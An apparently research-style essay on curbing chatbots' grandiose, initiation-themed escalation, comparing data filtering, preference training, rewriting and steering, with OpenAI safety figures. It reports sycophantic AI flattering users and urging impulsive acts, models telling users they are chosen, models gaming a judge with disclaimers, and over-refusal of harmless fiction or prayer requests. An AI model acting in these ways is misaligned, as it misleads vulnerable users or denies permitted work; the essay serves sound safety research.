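Chatbots write some of the text that a filter would target. Users post transcripts of mystical conversations and journalists quote from them, so later web crawls can collect that text.

A transcript of an AI assistant addressing a user in grandiose or initiation-themed language may influence a model more than a ritual manual of the same length, in which a priest addresses a novice. The transcript associates this language with AI assistants, which a developer wants to avoid. The question-and-answer format may also have affected the results of the fine-tuning experiments on misaligned personas.

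The evidence that such text could change a later model is indirect. *Alignment Pretraining* found only a modest effect from roughly 5 billion tokens of text about misaligned AIs, and no effect on the held-out questions. After post-training, the model trained on this text made misaligned choices less often than the unfiltered model. Mystical transcripts almost certainly make up much less than 1% of the web, so accidental exposure during the main part of pretraining would probably have little effect.

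Exposure late in pretraining is more worrying, because synthetic documents had a larger effect on the base model when the researchers added them near the end, and some late additions about misaligned AIs raised misalignment even after post-training. Developers who use recent forum posts in the final stage should check them for transcripts. Model outputs enter training data more directly when developers deliberately reuse them than when they arrive through the open web, as the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data suggest.

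Chatbot transcripts are easier to find than initiation-themed text in general. Most label the two speakers, and ChatGPT transcripts all date from its release in November 2022 or later. Running the classifier only on dialogue-format pages from that date onward would exclude nearly all scripture and most fantasy novels, which would greatly reduce the base-rate problem. The developer should keep critical articles that quote a chatbot and explain what went wrong, because they resemble the rephrased documents that helped Maini and colleagues' models.

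A researcher could measure the effect directly by continuing an OLMo base model's pretraining for a billion tokens, with mystical transcripts as 0%, 0.1% or 1% of the text and ordinary transcripts making up the difference. After identical post-training, she could compare the models' escalation rates. If even 1% makes no difference, the few transcripts in an ordinary web crawl are unlikely to matter.

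## Training against the behaviour, compared with filtering

If a model responds to questions about old gods with rites, its developer can target that escalation in post-training instead of pretraining the model again on different text. OpenAI has used post-training since 2025 to reduce sycophancy and improve replies to users with delusions. Nobody seems to have compared post-training with filtering pretraining data as a way to reduce mystical replies, so much of the evidence comes from other behaviours, mainly harmful compliance and refusal.

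### Ways to train against escalation

The simplest method is SFT on better replies. For "Tell me about Molech and the gate", an example reply could describe the Canaanite god in two sentences and then ask whether the user means the planet in Warhammer. The examples also need to include questions clear enough to answer directly, or the model will learn to ask for clarification every time. Later preference training can undo this training if the rejected answers ask more questions than the preferred ones, as they did in the data for Mistral.

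Preference pairs can train a model to choose one style over another. The developer pairs a grounded answer with a ceremonial answer to the same prompt and marks the grounded one as preferred. Both answers should contain the same facts and be about the same length, because the model learns from any consistent difference between them. If the ceremonial answers are always longer, the model may mostly learn to write shorter answers. Some pairs should favour the ceremonial answer, for example when a novelist asks for a rite or a Pagan asks for a prayer. Otherwise, the training could make the model refuse requests for fiction and religious writing in general.

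Reinforcement learning can cover a whole conversation if the model talks to simulated users while a judge model scores every reply. Let $q_t$ be the quality of the reply at turn $t$, and $e_t$ its escalation score from 0 (a plain answer) to 3 (a reply that gives the user a mission). For a conversation of $T$ replies, one possible reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t - \lambda \max_t e_t$$

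where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If one reply out of 20 gives the user a mission and the rest are plain, the average escalation score is only 0.15, which slightly better prose could outweigh. The maximum is 3. The reward is still only as good as the judge. A judge that reacts to ritual vocabulary will penalise hymns, and the model may learn to satisfy it with a disclaimer before continuing the rite.

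All of these methods can fail outside the situations they cover. A model that has learned to answer plainly about Molech may still compose a rite for Chemosh, or for Molech forty turns into a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations as one area where the company's safeguards can fall short. OpenAI has since tested safety summaries, which help a model recognise risks that become clear only over time. So far it has focused them on self-harm and harm to others.

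### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Post-training can also cause the problem. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

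OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the sycophancy. They included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, the main reward scores a plain reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 1.5 points above the plain one. With weights of 0.7 on the main reward and 0.3 on user ratings, the plain reply scores 0.25 higher overall. With equal weights it scores 0.25 lower, although neither signal has changed.

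OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched the update anyway.

The reversal took only days because OpenAI still had the previous version, but restoring it didn't remove the underlying tendency. The Atlantic reported its Molech conversations in July, nearly three months after the rollback.

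### Training on replies to delusions

OpenAI next addressed delusions directly. On 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. Some wrote ideal replies and others rated the model's answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example in which a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, says clearly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests talking to a friend or a professional.

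OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model version it covers with the one from 15 August. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on conversations about emotional reliance.

The test figures probably overstate the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Non-compliant replies fell by 90% on the mental health test, but OpenAI estimates that they fell by 65% in real use. In a separate comparison with GPT-4o, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies in a sample of 677. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so no model could satisfy all of them.

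The improvement still seems real, since Kirgis and colleagues' Spiral-Bench results for GPT-5 also improved sharply between August and October. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 46% to 44% on a test of short factual questions. The addendum includes no test of whether the new version refuses more requests for fiction or religious writing.

For its 2026 models, OpenAI used simulated users who adapt to the model's replies over a long conversation. The earlier tests had checked only the last reply, but these check every one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives the share of replies that complied with policy:

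| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% |

The dip at GPT-5.5 suggests that a gain in one model may not carry over to the next. Even at 99.1% compliance, about one in six 20-reply conversations would contain at least one violation if violations were independent. They probably cluster in fewer conversations, but those are the ones where escalation does the most harm.

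The same system card estimates the effect on ordinary traffic. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. Replies that violated the mental health policy fell from about 0.03% to 0.02%. This test is more representative than the one with simulated users, but it can't show whether the new model would have let the conversation escalate, because GPT-5.5 wrote all the earlier replies.

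OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports further improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to refuse harmless requests, so better safety doesn't have to come with more refusals. But OpenAI changed Astra's training at every stage, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the improvement isn't clear evidence for the effect of post-training alone.

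### Adding a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

A developer may want to keep training data that carries an unwanted trait. Transcripts of fantasy role-play, for instance, could teach a model to write good dialogue but also to treat every user as an initiate. Two defensive training methods try to teach the useful part without the trait. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "Speak as a high priest" to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. Preventative steering adds the trait's persona vector $v$ to the activations $h$ during training, giving $h + \alpha v$, and stops adding it afterwards.

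*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared steering and prompting as defences by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" answers. The model's evil score reached 91.7 out of 100 without a defence, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with prompting. Random vectors and neutral prompts barely helped, so the vector or prompt generally has to be related to the trait.

The methods differed much more when the model was already evil. Grant and colleagues took a model they had trained on the evil answers and kept training it on the same data. Steering lowered the score by 61 points compared with further training without a defence, while prompting lowered it by only 0.7. In this test, a single fixed prompt worked better than the three rotating prompts, but still much less well than steering.

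The direction of the training updates explains part of this difference. Without a defence, training on evil answers pushes the activations further along the evil direction. Steering changes the push, as the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to the steering strength shows:

$$\frac{dL}{d\alpha} = \sum_t v \cdot \nabla_{h_t} L$$

While this slope is negative, more of the trait would fit the data better, so training moves the activations towards it. Once the slope is positive, the vector is adding more of the trait than best fits the data, so training moves the activations away from it. In Qwen, the loss was lowest at $\alpha = 0.75$, and the main experiments used $\alpha = 2$. When Grant and colleagues removed the vector after training, the model's activations were further from evil than the original model's.

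A prompt, by contrast, makes the evil answers easier to predict, so the model has less to learn from them. This only reduces the push towards evil to about zero, so training puts little pressure on the model to lose a trait it already has.

Grant and colleagues tested the effect of the push's direction by controlling it during one epoch of training. Forcing it away from evil held the score to 0.5 on evil data, and forcing it towards evil raised the score to 97.7 on normal data. Removing this part of the update only weakened the protection provided by steering and did not affect the protection provided by prompting, so other mechanisms must contribute.

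If these results carry over to escalation, steering is the better choice for a habit that exists before SFT, such as accepting a user's claim to be chosen. The vector would need careful testing. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, an evil vector gave some protection against sycophancy, but a sycophancy vector gave little protection against evil. A vector for flattery might similarly fail to stop initiations.

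Neither method was best in every case. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting limited the evil score to 0.9, while steering limited it only to 55.8. Both methods can also keep a model from learning harmless things. When the evil answers were all in capital letters, an undefended Qwen learned to write almost entirely in capitals, but the defended models used them only about half the time. A defence strong enough to stop initiation-themed outputs might also keep a model from learning to write good fantasy dialogue.

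### The nearest direct comparison

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, comes closest to directly comparing filtering with training against a behaviour. It studied harmful compliance in OLMo 2 7B, not mysticism, and edited only the preference data for DPO, not the pretraining text.

After SFT, the model refused requests such as one for a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused these requests on their own, but often complied if they also contained a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The Molech conversations had a similar pattern, with ceremonial wording in place of the formatting instruction.

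To find the data responsible, Goodfire generated 150 prompts that the SFT version refused and the DPO version answered. For each prompt, it ran both replies through the SFT model and subtracted the average activation for the refusal from the average for the compliant reply. It then averaged these differences to get the probe. Goodfire calculated the same difference between the preferred and rejected answers in all 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the probe. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

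Goodfire then edited the data, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and tested each new model on 120 separate prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

The formula for DPO helps to explain why swapping beat removal. For a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, the loss is

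$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[m(y_+) - m(y_-)]\big), \qquad m(y) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $m(y)$ measures how much more probable the answer has become since SFT. At the start of DPO, $m$ is zero for both answers, so swapping the labels exactly reverses a pair's push on the parameters. Removing the pair only takes the push away. Swapping therefore trains against the behaviour using the same examples.

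Swapping a good pair by mistake also does more harm than deleting it, because the model learns to prefer the worse answer instead of just losing one example. This may be why swapping slightly lowered the model's score on school mathematics, while deleting the pairs caused no loss in mathematics, instruction following or the handling of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Removing all the answers from selected source models worked best and didn't hurt mathematics performance. A developer could try this against escalation by testing which source models write initiations and leaving out their answers. Goodfire still used attribution to choose the models, but errors on individual pairs mattered less.

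Once Goodfire had built the probe, using it to rank the full dataset took about 12 GPU-hours, or $30. A gradient-based method cost $320 and an LLM judge cost $500. The probe reduced the behaviour more than either of them when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but both did better than the probe when it removed the fewest pairs.

### When filtering the training examples fails

Rosser and Lee reported much weaker results for SFT data in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They took an OLMo 3 7B model from before its post-training, fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples and tracked seven behaviours. These included refusing harmful requests, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings were valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

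Refusal was the only behaviour that filtering reliably reduced more than random removal did. About 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% of examples didn't reduce how often the model produced it. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the seven behaviours, though validation and refusal were weaker or absent.

The attribution methods themselves could work. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and training on this mix produced misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that an LLM judge ranked highest reduced the rate to zero, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.94%. Filtering worked here because the cause was narrow and distinct.

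Rosser and Lee suspect that the other behaviours belong to an assistant persona that the model had already learned and that almost any chat data can bring out. Their starting model had already seen instruction data. When they started from an earlier checkpoint that had not, filtering worked somewhat better, especially on the validation of feelings.

Rosser and Lee also deleted all the bold formatting from the training examples, but the model used bold just as often. One commenter on their post reported that removing bold from the right examples did reduce it in a quick replication, so this result is unsettled. The study also used a small sample of the SFT data and a lightweight form of fine-tuning.

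Goodfire's 63% may therefore be too optimistic for escalation. Goodfire targeted a failure to refuse, and refusal is the behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. Telling a user they are chosen is closer to agreement and validation. Blank and colleagues also failed to reduce sycophancy by filtering with a similar activation-based ranking.

### Rewriting the same examples

A training example can be useful even if removing it has little effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues used EK-FAC influence scores to select 2.5% of the SFT data for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the answers. Each intervention used the same selection, so the comparison isolates the intervention's effect.

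The main target was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Deleting or upweighting examples had weak and inconsistent effects, although influence scores are supposed to predict these effects. Rewriting the answers as abstentions consistently made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples.

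They repeated the test with OLMo 2 7B, this time on the refusal of harmful requests. The table compares results for the examples that the influence scores ranked as most helpful to refusal with results for random examples. Higher numbers in the table are better.

| Intervention | Harmful requests | Harmless requests (XSTest) | Harmless requests (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 | 0.644 |
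| Delete | 0.784 | 0.472 | 0.696 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.536 | 0.604 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.252 | 0.764 |
| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 0.795 | 0.504 | 0.684 |

Rewriting the examples improved safety the most, and choosing them by influence clearly helped. Luo and colleagues attribute the large drop in the XSTest score to the model refusing harmless requests. But the score on WildJailbreak's harmless requests rose, so the size of this side effect is uncertain. Rewriting rituals as refusals therefore carries some risk that the model will also refuse ordinary requests about religion.

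For escalation, it would make more sense to rewrite the ceremonial answers as plain ones or as clarifying questions. The abstention results suggest that the questions used to select the examples matter. Luo and colleagues used questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises, and abstention rose most on those. It rose much less on questions that lacked necessary context, which are more like a question about "Molech and the gate". The developer should therefore select examples using ambiguous questions.

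### How the approaches compare

The table below labels the type of evidence for each cell. "Direct" evidence is a measurement of delusions, mania, sycophancy or emotional reliance. "Related" evidence is a measurement of another behaviour or of knowledge. "Inferred" means that nobody seems to have measured what the cell describes. No cell is based on a measurement of grandiose escalation itself.

| | Filtering pretraining text | Filtering post-training data | Training against the behaviour |
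|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Strong for narrow knowledge, mixed for behaviour (related) | 63% less harmful compliance (related), but no reduction in sycophancy (direct) | 65% fewer poor replies in difficult mental health conversations (direct) |
| Cost | A new pretraining run (inferred) | $30 to $500 to rank the pairs, plus one repeated stage (related) | One or more repeated stages, plus expert time (inferred) |
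| Speed | Months for a large model (inferred) | Days to weeks (inferred) | Seven weeks between GPT-5 versions (direct) |
| Side effects | Lost knowledge and sometimes weaker safety (related) | None on three tests of OLMo 2 (related) | Possible refusal of harmless requests (related) |
| Durability | Withstands some fine-tuning for knowledge (related), unclear for behaviour | Later training could restore the habit (inferred) | Gains fell and recovered between models (direct) |
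| Need for correct attribution | High (inferred) | High (related) | Low for new examples, higher for swapping or rewriting (inferred) |

Training against the behaviour takes far less compute than filtering. If a preference pair averages 1,000 tokens, Goodfire's 378,000 pairs contain about 0.4 billion tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of OLMo 2's pretraining data. Even a small research group could therefore realistically repeat DPO. OpenAI's work with clinicians would be harder to copy, but a developer can start with a few thousand dialogues about ambiguous words.

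Filtering has a clearer advantage in durability, at least for knowledge. Anyone who has an open model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing, but the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted relearning the missing biology. Inviting users into rites is a habit, though, not knowledge of that kind. And because the company that runs a closed model like ChatGPT controls its weights, the company's own next update is more likely to bring the behaviour back than fine-tuning by outsiders.

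The side effects of filtering also depend on the method, as Rathi and Radford showed by comparing token and document filters. Training against escalation at least leaves the model's knowledge of cults and psychosis in place.

The strongest practical argument for post-training is that it can work even if the developer hasn't correctly identified the source of the behaviour. A developer can teach a model to ask what the user means by "Molech" without knowing whether the model's vocabulary came from Warhammer or occult manuals. Attribution is still useful for finding bad preference pairs or the model that wrote them. It would matter much more if the developer planned to delete part of the pretraining corpus.

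The models from the 51-run design allow a fair comparison on escalation, since some were trained without game lore. The researcher could post-train two copies of each model, one in the ordinary way and one with new preference pairs about ambiguous words. Suppose the full-corpus model escalates in 20% of conversations after ordinary post-training and 4% with the new pairs, while the model without lore escalates in 17% and 3%. Removing the lore would then lower escalation by only one percentage point beyond what the new pairs achieved.

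She should run these tests in both long and short conversations, and include requests for prayers and fantasy scenes to catch excessive refusal. She could then fine-tune every model on school mathematics and test again to see which improvement lasts. If the rate in the model trained on the new pairs returned to 20% while the filtered model stayed at 17%, filtering would have a small but more durable benefit. If the rate in the model trained on the new pairs stayed near 4%, there would be little reason to filter out the lore.
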